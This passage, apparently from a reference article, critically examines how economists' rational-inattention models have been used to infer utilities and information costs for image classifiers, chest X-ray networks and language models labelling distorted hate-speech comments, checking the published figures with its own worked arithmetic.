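This rule favours unequal utilities. Two utilities of about 0.71 have squares that add up to 1, as do utilities of 1 and 0, but the first pair sums to about 1.41 and the second to 1. The rule therefore pushes as many utilities as possible towards zero. In the published results, every wrong answer has a utility of zero, so the only number left for each class is the value of labelling it correctly.

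The hundredfold priority of VGG16 for trucks over ships is the ratio of two such numbers, 170.69 and 1.43, under the fast schedule. Pattanayak and colleagues see this ordering of the classes as a main benefit of the method. (Values this large can't have squares that add up to 1, so the published figures must be in some other unit. Only the ratios within one comparison can have a meaning.)

Two fictional classifiers show what the rule does. Ships and trucks are equally common, a wrong answer is worth 0, a correct "ship" is worth 1 and a correct "truck" is worth *w*:

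| Classifier | Ships labelled correctly | Trucks labelled correctly | Values of *w* that fit | Sparsest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 81% | 80% | 0.24 to 4.05 | a ship is worth 4.2 trucks |
| D | 80% | 81% | 0.25 to 4.21 | a truck is worth 4.2 ships |

When classifier C answers "ship", it is right 81 times for every 20 times that the picture shows a truck. A correct "truck" can therefore be worth at most 81/20 = 4.05 times as much as a correct "ship", because otherwise C would do better to answer "truck". When C answers "truck", it is right 80 times for every 19 times that the picture shows a ship, so a correct "ship" can be worth at most 80/19 = 4.21 times as much as a correct "truck". The rule picks the more unequal of these two extremes, which is 4.21.

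Classifier D differs from C by one percentage point in each row, but its supposed preference is the opposite of C's. Both classifiers' results are consistent with equal values for ships and trucks.

The same limits apply to the shared-utility test with 20 networks, because only NIAS restricts the shared utilities. If wrong answers are worth zero, NIAS requires for every network and every pair of classes a and b that

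P(a, "a") × u(a) ≥ P(b, "a") × u(b)

where u(a) is the value of labelling class a correctly. A high utility for trucks relative to ships is therefore possible only if the networks rarely answer "ship" when the picture shows a truck. This is a fact about one kind of mistake, and it could hold for a network with no priorities at all.

The inequality can also be used to check the published numbers. AlexNet under the medium schedule has a utility of 202.78 for dogs and 1.00 for cats. For these values to satisfy the inequality, each of the 20 AlexNets must correctly label at least 203 cats for every dog it calls a cat, so dogs must make up less than 0.5% of its "cat" answers. CIFAR-10 classifiers are best known for confusing cats and dogs, so it is hard to believe that all 20 networks met this limit, especially the one trained for only 10 epochs.

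For LeNet, a small and much less accurate network, the fast-schedule utilities would require its "cat" answers to include more than 11 cats for every dog, which seems just as unlikely. Either the published utilities do not satisfy the test, or some wrong answers have utilities that the published results omit. Pattanayak and colleagues say their results and code are public, so other researchers could settle this without training new networks.

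One possible cause is the optimisation. The inequalities for separate utilities are convex, but requiring the squares to add up to exactly 1 makes the problem non-convex, because the average of two different points on a sphere lies inside it. A solver can then stop at a solution that is best only among those nearby, and which one it finds may depend on where it started.

### Stability across training schedules

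The sparsest utilities for VGG16 differ across the three training schedules, which suggests that they do not describe a lasting priority of the architecture. The medium schedule reverses the order of trucks and ships, and under the slow schedule their values are close, at 17.09 for trucks and 20.28 for ships. Cats have the highest value of all ten classes under the medium schedule, at 297.61, and the second-lowest under the slow schedule, at 11.11.

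Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same classes. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These correlations are this reference's own arithmetic from the published utilities:

| Architecture | Fast and medium | Fast and slow | Medium and slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| AlexNet | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.20 |
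| VGG16 | −0.28 | −0.47 | −0.22 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.48 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Network-in-Network | 0.21 | −0.08 | −0.47 |

With ten classes, two unrelated orderings have a correlation beyond about ±0.65 only 5% of the time, so LeNet's orderings seem to be related. For the other four architectures, the average correlation is −0.12, so knowing the order of the classes under one schedule doesn't help predict it under another.

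This instability may come from the rule that picks one utility function out of many, rather than from the networks. The networks do differ, because their schedules changed how they trained, but the inequalities don't require their utilities to differ. A utility function that gives one point for every correct label passes the shared-utility test if the images given each label belong to that class more often than to any other single class. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers easily meet this condition. All 15 comparisons are then compatible with networks that value every class equally, but the rule of picking the sparsest solution excludes this possibility.

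It is also the most natural guess from the way the networks trained. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, and Pattanayak and colleagues don't mention giving any class extra weight. (Later work on chest X-ray classifiers sets such weights deliberately, which makes it possible to compare inferred and known priorities.)

LeNet's greater stability is harder to explain. Its frequent mistakes may leave the solver a narrower set of utilities to choose from, so that it finds similar ones each time. LeNet may also make the same kinds of mistakes whatever the schedule.

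The researchers could report the range of ratios between two classes that fits each comparison, instead of a single ratio. If the ranges for different schedules overlap, the data are not evidence that the priority changed. They could also retrain the networks on the same schedule with different random starting weights. If the ordering changes as much as it did between schedules, the schedule isn't the cause.

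Pattanayak and colleagues also use the sparsest solution to compare information costs. Averaged over the three schedules, the cost of learning accurate image features is highest for AlexNet and lowest for ResNet-50. But in the shared-utility model we can multiply every cost by 10 and divide every network's weight on cost by 10 without affecting any inequality. We can do this separately for each architecture, and nothing in the data links their scales, so the order has no clear meaning. Nor does it match computing effort in any simple way, since a standard ResNet-50 needs several times as much computation per picture as a standard AlexNet.

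### Predicting accuracy at new noise levels

Pattanayak and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images and predicted how accurate other networks would be at noise levels left out of the fit. They present this as a way to avoid training a new network for every noise level.

They added Gaussian noise to each pixel of the training pictures, with a variance of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2.0. The prediction then takes four steps:

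1. Compute an error table for each of the 11 noise levels.
2. Find a separate utility function for each level and a shared cost function, using the solution with the largest margin.
3. For a new level halfway between two fitted ones, such as 1.05, take the average of the two neighbouring utility functions.
4. Find the error table that maximises expected utility minus information cost for these averaged utilities.

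They did this for the ten midpoints from 1.05 to 1.95 and compared the predicted share of correct answers in each class with that of networks trained at those levels. The predictions were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points for ResNet-50, 3.6 for AlexNet, 3.9 for LeNet, 4.1 for VGG16 and 4.2 for Network-in-Network. (The text gives 3.5 for Network-in-Network, but the errors for its ten classes average 4.2.) The largest error for any class was 5.9 points, for dogs in Network-in-Network.

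The paper's claim of more than 94% accuracy comes from subtracting this 5.9% from 100%. If a network labels 70% of dogs correctly, a prediction of 64% or 76% would be about as bad as the worst published result. Each published error is an average over ten noise levels, so errors at single levels can be larger. The model doesn't predict which dogs the network will get wrong, so the 94% is not the share of pictures on which their labels agree. Pattanayak and colleagues outline a way to label individual pictures using image features as the states, but leave it for future research.

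They also compare the full predicted and actual error tables using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical. The divergence ranges from 0.006 for ResNet-50 to 0.018 for Network-in-Network, and they call the decisions statistically similar. As a rough guide, suppose the only outcomes were "right" and "wrong". If the network was right 80% of the time and the prediction was 72%, the divergence would be about 0.017, using natural logarithms.

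These predictions cover very small changes in noise. Raising the variance from 1.0 to 1.05 raises the standard deviation by only 2.5%. The paper does not give the scale of the pixel values, so it is unclear how strong the noise was overall. It would be almost invisible if pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but would overwhelm the image if they ran from 0 to 1.

#### The missing baseline

The obvious alternative is to interpolate the error tables directly. If a class has an accuracy of 80% at variance 1.0 and 78% at 1.1, the predicted accuracy at 1.05 is 79%. This needs no utilities, costs or solver. Pattanayak and colleagues compare their method only with interpolating the networks' weights, which they reject because each network has hundreds of thousands of weights. An error table for ten classes has 90 free numbers, fewer than the 100 in each utility function.

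In a simple case, the economic model gives exactly the same prediction as direct interpolation. (The calculation is not in the paper.) Suppose there are two equally common classes and two networks, one with 80% accuracy in each class and one with 78%. A correct answer is worth 1.00 to the 80% network and 0.96 to the 78% network, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. NIAC requires the difference between their information costs to lie between

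0.02 × 0.96 = 0.0192 and 0.02 × 1.00 = 0.0200

The largest margin puts it in the middle, at 0.0196. If c₈₀ and c₇₈ are the two networks' costs, the reconstructed cost of an accuracy q is the larger of

c₈₀ + 1.00 × (q − 0.80) and c₇₈ + 0.96 × (q − 0.78)

These two lines cross at q = 0.79. The cost of each additional unit of accuracy is 0.96 below 79% and 1.00 above it. At the noise level halfway between the two networks, a correct answer is worth the average of their utilities, 0.98. More accuracy is therefore worth its cost up to 79% but not beyond, so the model predicts 79%.

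The prediction varies with the cost difference we choose from the permitted range, but it always stays between 78% and 80%. If the true accuracy also lies between its neighbours, the prediction cannot be far off. With 11 networks and ten classes, the result need not be the exact average, and several error tables may tie for best. But the model's only information about the new noise level comes from the tables that direct interpolation would use.

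Errors of 3 or 4 points are rather large for such small steps. Accuracy in a single class may vary by this much between training runs, in which case no method could do much better. Inferring utilities first may also make the prediction worse. Running the simple baseline on the same error tables would distinguish these explanations. Until someone does, the experiment shows that the error tables of neighbouring noise levels resemble each other, but not that utilities and information costs help to predict them.

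### Vision transformers with 80 classes

The journal version adds two experiments with a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. Pattanayak and colleagues took a transformer already trained on ImageNet-21k, a large image collection, and attached a new final layer to classify 80 kinds of pictures.

The noise experiment used pictures from Tiny ImageNet and added training noise with variances of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.1. The training-time experiment used CIFAR-100 and recorded error tables after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 epochs. Both sets of five networks passed the test with separate utilities, and the reported margins were 0.01 and 0.02.

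Five networks with 80 classes would have 32,000 utilities. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers set the utility of every wrong answer to zero, which leaves 400. This makes mistaking a cat for a dog exactly as bad as mistaking it for a bus, so the experiments can't show which kinds of mistakes a network "tries" hardest to avoid, although such comparisons are part of the paper's case for the method.

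The solutions with the largest margin contain almost no preferences between classes either. Utilities can range from 0 to 1, but about 95% of the 400 utilities in the training-time experiment are 0.50, and those in the noise experiment range only from 0.38 to 0.63. A solver might well return values near the middle if the data hardly distinguish one utility from another.

In a smaller calculation with 25 classes, Pattanayak and colleagues let the utilities of wrong answers vary. For the network with the least noise, correct answers have utilities between 0.92 and 1.00, and most wrong answers are close to 0.48. A correct answer is again worth about half a point more than a wrong one for every class, whereas the sparsest solutions have hundredfold differences in priority between classes. The networks and the version of the test also differ, but we would expect this contrast if those differences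 in priority came largely from a rule that favours unequal numbers.

The published utilities are also difficult to reconcile with the margins. After 8 and 10 epochs, the utilities in both networks are 0.50 for almost all of the 80 classes and within 0.01 of that for the rest. Two networks with identical utilities can satisfy NIAC only with zero margin. Allowing for rounding, the inequality for a pair of networks limits ε to about 0.005. Dividing by the squared norm of the utilities, which is about 20, gives a margin of at most 0.0003, but the reported margin is 0.02.

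Pattanayak and colleagues say they normalised the utilities to lie between 0 and 1. If they did this separately for each network, the original values could have had a larger margin. But in that case the published numbers no longer show how much more utility one network assigns to a correct answer than another does, which is the quantity the model uses to explain why some networks are more accurate.

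## Classifiers whose loss function is known

Almost any set of error tables passes the test when the utilities are unconstrained. But with a trained network, an analyst doesn't have to infer which answers count as good, because someone chose the loss function that training minimises. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) therefore trained a medical classifier under several loss functions they chose and inferred only the information cost. They contrast this with Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's approach, which treats each network's utility function as unobservable.

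When the loss functions are known, data can fail the test. In Caplin and Dean's example with known prizes, a person's choices implied contradictory information costs. Fixing the loss functions in advance prevents an analyst from explaining away such a contradiction by changing how much each problem matters, which would be possible if the analyst could choose the utilities freely.

### The chest X-ray experiment

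The classifier closely follows CheXNeXt, an influential network that detects chest diseases in X-rays. Caplin, Martin and Marx used it only for pneumonia. Their 112,120 X-rays come from a collection with computer-generated disease labels, and 1.27% are labelled "pneumonia". The state is whether an X-ray has this label, and the action is a confidence score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

The loss function is weighted cross-entropy, where *a* is the score:

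−β log(a) if the X-ray shows pneumonia

−(1 − β) log(1 − a) if it does not

At β = 0.5 both kinds of error count equally. The researchers trained networks at β = 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, where errors on pneumonia cases count 2.3, 9 and 99 times as much as equally large errors on other X-rays. An earlier version of the classifier used a weight of about 0.99 because pneumonia is rare in the data.

Training involves chance, so the researchers trained hundreds of networks at each weight. The score for an X-ray is the average over those networks that had not seen it in training. The appendix gives 480 networks per weight and 96 scores per X-ray. (These numbers don't fit together, because each network left out a tenth of the X-rays for testing, which gives 48 scores. A footnote counts 400 training runs per weight.)

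### Loss calibration

A confidence score of 0.56 sounds like a 56% chance of pneumonia. Under a weighted loss function it can mean something very different, because the best score is no longer the true probability. If an X-ray has a risk γ of showing pneumonia, the expected loss is lowest at

a = βγ / (1 − β − γ + 2βγ)

At β = 0.99 and the average risk of 1.27%, the numerator is 0.01257 and the denominator is 0.02245, which gives a score of 0.56. The weight multiplies the odds of pneumonia by β / (1 − β), which is 99 here.

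| True risk | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27% | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

*Loss calibration* means that replacing any score with another wherever it occurs never lowers the average loss. It is the NIAS condition with known losses in place of utilities. For the ship and truck classifier, NIAS only limited the value of a correct "truck" to a wide range, but here it allows exactly one score for each level of risk.

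To check the prediction, the researchers divided the scores at each weight into ten equal groups and plotted each group's average score against the share of its X-rays that showed pneumonia. The points lie close to the predicted curves, which is a substantial result because the calculation had no adjustable parameters. However, the result may depend on averaging many networks, since single deep networks are often overconfident. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in the journal version of *Modeling Machine Learning*, think averaging probably explains why theirs were not.

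The formula can also be inverted to convert a score back into a risk. At β = 0.99, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a risk of only 8.3%. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) uses this kind of correction to recover probabilities from a weighted classifier's scores, and validates it on the same pneumonia task.

### Two models of learning

Loss calibration concerns how a network uses what it has learned. Caplin, Martin and Marx then compare two models of how the loss function affects what the network learns.

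In *capacity-constrained learning*, training picks the strategy with the lowest loss from a fixed set of feasible attention strategies. This matches the common idea that a machine learning algorithm finds the best available fit to its loss function. In *costly learning*, training minimises the loss plus an information cost, which can vary with the strategy but not with the loss function. Capacity-constrained learning is the special case in which this cost is zero for feasible strategies and infinite for all others.

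Both tests start from a matrix G. The entry G(m, n) is the average loss under loss function *m* if we use the attention strategy that the network learned under loss function *n* and convert its scores to suit *m*. Here are the published values, multiplied by 100:

| Evaluated at | Trained at β = 0.7 | Trained at β = 0.9 | Trained at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
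| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

Only values in the same row are comparable, because each row uses a different loss function.

### The fixed-set model fails

If all networks choose from the same set of strategies, none can do better by using another network's strategy, so the lowest value in each row should be the one where the training and evaluation weights match. This is true only in the first row. The networks trained at β = 0.7 have the lowest loss under all three loss functions. The data reject the fixed-set model with p = 0.0014, which the journal version gives as 0.001.

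The differences are small. Giving every X-ray the average risk would produce a loss of 1.540 at β = 0.99, in the units of the table. The networks trained at 0.99 improve on this by 0.170, and those trained at 0.7 by about 0.175, or 3% more. (The baseline is not in the paper, but follows from the loss function and the share of pneumonia cases.)

The rejection is less certain than the p-value implies. The researchers estimated sampling error by drawing 10,000 random samples from the finished predictions. This accounts for chance in the selection of X-rays but not in the training, so a new set of trained networks could give somewhat different results.

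They also computed G assuming the scores are perfectly loss-calibrated. Slight miscalibration in the networks trained at 0.99 would raise their loss even if they had learned just as much. For an X-ray of average risk, a score of 0.59 instead of 0.56 adds about 0.004 to the loss in the table's units, which is the whole difference between training at 0.99 and at 0.9. Such an error would be hard to see on the researchers' logarithmic plots.

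### The costly-learning model barely passes

Information costs could explain the pattern if they are higher for the strategies learned at lower β. Under the NIAC condition, the model fails if giving each network in some loop the next network's strategy lowers the total loss.

Three networks have only five loops, but 20 networks have more than 10^17. Caplin and colleagues therefore use the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths:

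1. For each pair of loss functions *m* and *n*, compute the direct change in loss, G(m, n) − G(m, m).
2. Pick one network as a possible intermediate stop. Wherever the route from *m* to *n* through that network has a lower sum than the current entry, replace the entry.
3. Repeat this for every other network.
4. Look at the diagonal, which contains the routes from each network back to itself. A negative number there means that some loop lowers the total loss.

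These are the results for the X-ray networks, in units of 0.00001:

| From | To β = 0.7 | To β = 0.9 | To β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 0 | 2.548 | 12.467 |
| β = 0.9 | −2.529 | 0 | 9.938 |
| β = 0.99 | −6.993 | −4.463 | 0 |

The entry from 0.99 to 0.7 illustrates the second step. The direct change is about −5, but going through 0.9 gives −4.463 − 2.529 ≈ −6.99, so the algorithm uses this lower sum.

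The diagonal contains only zeros, so the data are consistent with costly learning, but only by a very small margin. If the networks trained at 0.7 and 0.9 exchanged strategies, the loss would rise by 2.548 units under one function and fall by 2.529 units under the other. The total would rise by only 0.019 units, or 0.00000019, while the losses themselves are between 0.03 and 0.04. The condition held in only 53% of the random samples.

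The researchers argue that the test was nevertheless powerful, because any other assignment of the three strategies to the three loss functions would have failed. But this would be true of any data that pass, because the cycle condition holds exactly when the observed assignment has the lowest total loss of all possible assignments. There are six possible assignments, and unless there is a tie, only one has the lowest total. If the weights had no influence on what the networks learned, the data would still pass one time in six.

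The other four assignments would each raise the total by at least 5.47 units. The evidence that the strategy learned at 0.99 matches the 0.99 loss function is therefore stronger than the evidence for the order of 0.7 and 0.9, which is close to chance. The researchers' calibration plots also include an unweighted classifier with β = 0.5. Adding it to the cycle test would have allowed 24 assignments and made passing by chance less likely.

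### What the inferred costs mean

If we set the cost of the strategy learned at 0.99 to zero, the table implies the following limits, again in units of 0.00001:

| Strategy learned at | Lowest possible cost | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 6.993 | 12.467 |
| β = 0.9 | 4.463 | 9.938 |

The cost therefore falls as the weight on pneumonia rises. Caplin and colleagues find this sensible because a lower β puts more weight on X-rays without pneumonia, which are far more common, so learning more about them is worth a higher cost. However, this ordering of costs follows from the failure of the fixed-set model. The strategy learned at β = 0.7 has the lowest loss under every loss function, so only a higher cost can explain why the other networks did not learn it.

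The difference between the costs at 0.7 and 0.9 must lie between 2.529 and 2.548. The width of this range, 0.019, is also the margin by which the data passed the test, so its narrowness is not evidence of a precise estimate. With slightly different data, no cost would have been possible.

In the first version of their paper, Caplin and colleagues wrote that the costs reflect the algorithm's intrinsic difficulty in learning. They later called the costs *pseudo-costs* and warned that these may be unrelated to any real resource. They compare pseudo-costs to implicit regularisation, the idea that training favours simpler networks as if the loss function contained an extra penalty for complexity.

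A loss function could affect how much real effort training takes. Training of this kind reduces the step size when the loss stops improving and ends early if it doesn't recover, so different weights may lead to different numbers of epochs. The researchers suggest comparing the pseudo-costs with running time, energy use and epochs. They report no such comparison, so the pseudo-costs are currently just the differences in loss restated, without independent support.

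### The same test with people

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proves that data satisfy the fixed-set condition if and only if some fixed set of strategies could explain them. The condition implies both NIAS and NIAC and is stricter than the two together.

They applied it to earlier experiments with people. One used Caplin and Dean's task, with 49 or 51 red balls, but a correct answer raised the chance of winning a cash prize by 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 67% to 71%, 72% and 75%, which the fixed-set model cannot explain. The model also failed when people identified the most common shape in a picture. It did not clearly fail when people judged the size of an angle (p = 0.45 and 0.72 at two prize levels), perhaps because extra effort hardly improves such judgements.

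Costly learning therefore fits both people and X-ray networks better than a fixed set does, but the evidence for people is more convincing. When the reward was 5 points, people would have gained 0.21 points on average by using their attention strategy from the 40-point condition. When the reward was 40 points, they would have lost 1.6 points by using their strategy from the 5-point condition, so a cost can easily explain both choices. For the networks, the corresponding gain and loss were nearly equal, at 2.529 and 2.548.

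The effects also differ in direction. People learned more when all the stakes rose, but the networks learned less useful information when the stakes shifted towards pneumonia, even for avoiding missed pneumonia cases.

### Why weighted training can backfire

This has a practical consequence because engineers often weight the most important errors more heavily. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. One group of networks was trained with a loss function that gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. The other was trained with an unweighted loss, and the researchers then adjusted its predicted probabilities using a multi-class version of the loss-calibration formula. They evaluated both groups on the weighted loss.

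They used a deep network for chest X-rays and vision transformers for the CIFAR pictures, with five training runs for each method. The table shows the average weighted loss (lower is better):

| Class with extra weight | Weighted training | Adjusted afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
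| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

In every case except infiltration, the worst run with later adjustment beat the best run with weighted training. The final classifications benefited less. Their average value, with the same weights, rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and 0.1% for cats, and did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

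These results extend the case against the fixed-set model to other diseases, ordinary pictures and a newer architecture. They don't add to the evidence for costly learning, because the cycle test also requires evaluating the weighted networks on the unweighted loss.

#### Weaker incentives or fewer useful examples

Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing *choosing* an answer given the network's information from *learning* to tell the classes apart. Weighting gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning. Suppose that, given the network's information, pneumonia and no pneumonia are equally likely. With a weight of 99 to 1, the network should give pneumonia a score of 0.99. Even conclusive evidence of pneumonia would hardly change this score, so the loss function gives little reward for learning to find it.

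The size of this effect depends on the risk. With two classes and weights that add up to 1, when the risk is 50%, the weighted loss rewards a small gain in information about it 1/25 as much as the unweighted loss does. At a risk of 1%, the two losses reward it equally, and below 1% the weighted loss rewards it more. (These figures are not in the paper, although it notes that the incentive can be stronger at extreme probabilities.) Pneumonia cases make up only 0.3% of the training data in this experiment, so for most X-rays the weighting should weaken the incentive little or not at all.

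A simpler explanation is that weighted training relies on fewer examples. In the earlier experiment, the loss function with β = 0.99 puts 56% of its weight on the roughly 1,400 X-rays with pneumonia. A common measure of this effect is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. By this measure, the networks trained with β = 0.7 used the equivalent of 98% of the data, those trained with 0.9 used 60%, and those trained with 0.99 used only 4%. Networks with larger effective sample sizes also learned better, and this explanation doesn't assume an information cost.

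Autor and colleagues consider a related argument, that unweighted estimates are generally more precise. They object that unweighted networks should then also do better without any adjustment, when in fact they do much worse than weighted ones. This objection does not rule out the explanation, because an unadjusted score estimates the risk, while the weighted loss rewards a different number. Even a very precise estimate of the risk would do badly until it was converted to that number.

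Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing losses on the training pictures. If the weighted networks do better on those and worse on new pictures, they have probably relied too heavily on a small number of examples. If they do worse on both, the weighted loss has made learning less effective. Repeating the experiment with much more data would also help, because a gap caused by too few examples should shrink.

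## Language models classifying distorted text

With the X-ray classifiers, the researchers knew the loss function and left the form of the information cost open. An analyst can instead assume that information costs λ times mutual information. Then λ is the only unknown in the cost function, and one error table is enough to calculate it. Zhao and Abdi used this approach on four commercial language models that had to recognise hate speech in damaged text. Their paper appeared in July 2026 in the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

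### A price for each unit of information

The mutual information between the state x and the answer a is

I = Σ_x Σ_a P(x, a) × ln [P(a | x) / P(a)]

The ratio compares how often a network gives an answer in one state with how often it gives that answer overall. If the answers don't depend on the state, every ratio is 1 and I is zero. If a network always identifies which of two equally likely states is true, I is ln 2, or about 0.69. (This is 1 bit. All values of λ below use natural logarithms.)

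In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay motivate this cost with an agent who learns by asking yes-or-no questions and incurs a cost for each one. The agent's expected cost is then proportional to the expected number of questions.

Suppose there are two equally likely states, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. An agent with accuracy p in both states has a utility after costs of

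p − λ × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

A small increase in accuracy adds 1 per unit to the first term and λ × ln[p / (1 − p)] per unit to the cost. The agent stops when the two are equal:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = 1/λ

An accuracy of 90% therefore implies 1/λ = ln 9, so λ is about 0.455. At this λ, the agent's net utility is 0.733 with 90% accuracy, compared with 0.712 for 80% and 0.725 for 95%.

The same reasoning works for any number of states and answers. If the agent gives answer a slightly more often in state x, this adds u(x, a) per unit of probability to its utility and λ × ln[P(a | x) / P(a)] to its cost. If the difference were larger for one answer than for another, the agent could gain by giving the better one more often. At the optimum, the difference is therefore the same number k(x) for every answer that the agent uses:

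u(x, a) − λ ln[P(a | x) / P(a)] = k(x)

Solving for P(a | x), and picking k(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives Matějka and McKay's choice rule, which earlier produced exact utilities for the ship and truck classifier:

P(a | x) = P(a) exp(u(x, a)/λ) / Σ_b P(b) exp(u(x, b)/λ)

The overall frequencies P(a) are also part of the solution, because they must equal the average of P(a | x) over the states. If nothing distinguishes the answers in advance, P(a) is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the multinomial logit model that economists have long used to describe choices.

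### From an error table to λ

If a correct answer a is worth 1 in state x and the other answer b is worth 0, dividing the rule for a by the rule for b gives

1/λ = ln[P(a | x) / P(b | x)] − ln[P(a) / P(b)]

Each row of an error table thus gives its own estimate of λ. If we assume equal rewards for both classes in the fictional ship and truck classifier, the truck row gives λ = 0.56 and the ship row gives 0.80. No single λ fits both rows, so either the rewards differ or the cost is not mutual information. An analyst who still wants a single value has to compromise between the rows, for example by least squares.

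The assumption is even more restrictive across several environments, because the accuracy at one reward fixes λ, which then predicts the accuracy at every other reward. Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested this with the red-ball task, in which people's accuracy rose only from 67% to 75% as the reward rose from 5 to 95 percentage points. The 67% implies a λ of about 7, and with that λ people should have made almost no mistakes at the larger reward. The 75% implies a λ of about 86.

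Averages can mislead when people have different costs, but the pattern also appeared in individuals. In 221 comparisons between two rewards, people adjusted their accuracy significantly too little 66 times and too much 8 times. So λ was not a fixed property of these people, even though only the reward changed.

Matějka and McKay point out that the rule also holds when the total cost is not proportional to mutual information, as long as λ is the marginal cost at the optimum. This marginal cost can differ between problems, so a good fit to one environment does not justify using the same λ in another.

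It can't confirm the form of the cost either. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for one given prior, a suitable information cost lets rationally inattentive choices match any additive random-utility model, in which mistakes come from random changes in utility.

### What damaged text does to accuracy

Suppose a network classifies clean text with 90% accuracy, so that λ is 0.455. Now someone distorts the text so that 20% of the time it appears to belong to the opposite class. If the network reads the damaged text as well as it read the clean text, its answer matches the original label with probability

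0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The second term covers cases where the distortion reverses the evidence and the network misreads it. An analyst who ignored the distortion would calculate λ = 1 / ln(0.74/0.26), or about 0.96, and would conclude that λ had doubled, although only the text had changed.

Attention might also respond to the damage. If the reward depends on the original label, a network that reads the damaged text correctly is right only 80% of the time, and one that misreads it is still right 20% of the time. Reading correctly is then worth 0.6 instead of 1. With the same λ, the best accuracy in reading the damaged text falls to 79%, and the accuracy for the original label is

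0.79 × 0.8 + 0.21 × 0.2 ≈ 0.67

An analyst who assumed that perception had stayed at 90% would infer from this 67% that the distortion reverses 28% of the texts instead of 20%.

With data from one noise level, the analyst can't tell how much of the loss comes from distortion and how much from λ. All of the following combinations produce an accuracy of 74% if reading the damaged text correctly is worth 1:

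| Texts that the distortion reverses | Accuracy in reading the damaged text | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.72 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.455 |
| 26% | 100% | 0 |

### The hate-speech experiment

Zhao and Abdi tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5 and Gemini-2.0. Each model classified 400 online comments, half of them hateful, at each of the eleven noise levels. The noise level, p, is the probability that the distortion alters a word. In the main experiment, the four operations (scrambling, replacing, deleting and inserting characters) were equally likely. All models received the same instruction, without examples.

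The comments come from a collection that Kennedy and colleagues published in 2020. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) also used the collection and reports that it contains 40,000 comments. According to *Identifying Hate Speech Peddlers in Online Platforms* (2024), crowd workers judged whether each comment was hate speech and rated its toxicity from 1 to 5. The "true" state is therefore a human judgement. If a flawless reader disagreed with the crowd about 10% of the comments, the method would still assign that reader a λ of 0.455.

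The toxicity scale could also be used to test the cost function, but Zhao and Abdi do not report such a test. The choice rule depends only on rewards, so it predicts that a network misses mildly and extremely hateful comments equally often. Dean and Neligh tested the same kind of prediction with people. It fit poorly when people judged the number of red balls, where similar numbers are harder to tell apart, but it was a reasonable approximation in a task with letters.

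The way comments were batched makes all the accuracies hard to interpret. Zhao and Abdi sent comments to the models in batches, and noticed that after finding one hateful comment, a model was more likely to label others in the batch as hateful. To reduce this effect, they put only comments with the same true label into a batch. But this makes a model that carries its label over from one comment to the next more likely to be right. The measured accuracies may therefore be higher than they would be for comments sent singly, and errors within a batch are probably not independent.

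#### The extended model

The model builds on *Optimal Decision Making with Rational Inattention Using Noisy Data* (Zhao, Abdi and colleagues, 2023), which used a stock-trading example to show how to estimate a noise level together with an information cost. In the model, Y is the original label, V is the unobserved class that the damaged text still conveys, and A is the network's answer.

Distortion can make a hateful comment look harmless, but never the reverse. The probability that it hides a hateful comment is the *hiding rate*

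q = α × p^β, up to a maximum of 1

so half the comments are harmless to begin with, and a share of (1 + q)/2 looks harmless after the distortion. The network receives a reward r if its answer matches V and pays λ per unit of information about V. With E = exp(r/λ), the optimal overall frequency of the answer "not hate speech" is

N = ½ + q (E + 1) / [2 (E − 1)], up to a maximum of 1

The choice rule then gives the probability of a correct answer about V when the text looks harmless (s₁) and when it looks hateful (s₂):

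s₁ = N E / (N E + 1 − N)

s₂ = (1 − N) E / [N + (1 − N) E]

Finally, the accuracy for the original label is

½ s₁ + ½ [(1 − q) s₂ + q (1 − s₁)]

The last term covers hidden hate speech, which the network flags only when it misreads the text. (Two of these formulas are rearranged versions of the published ones.)

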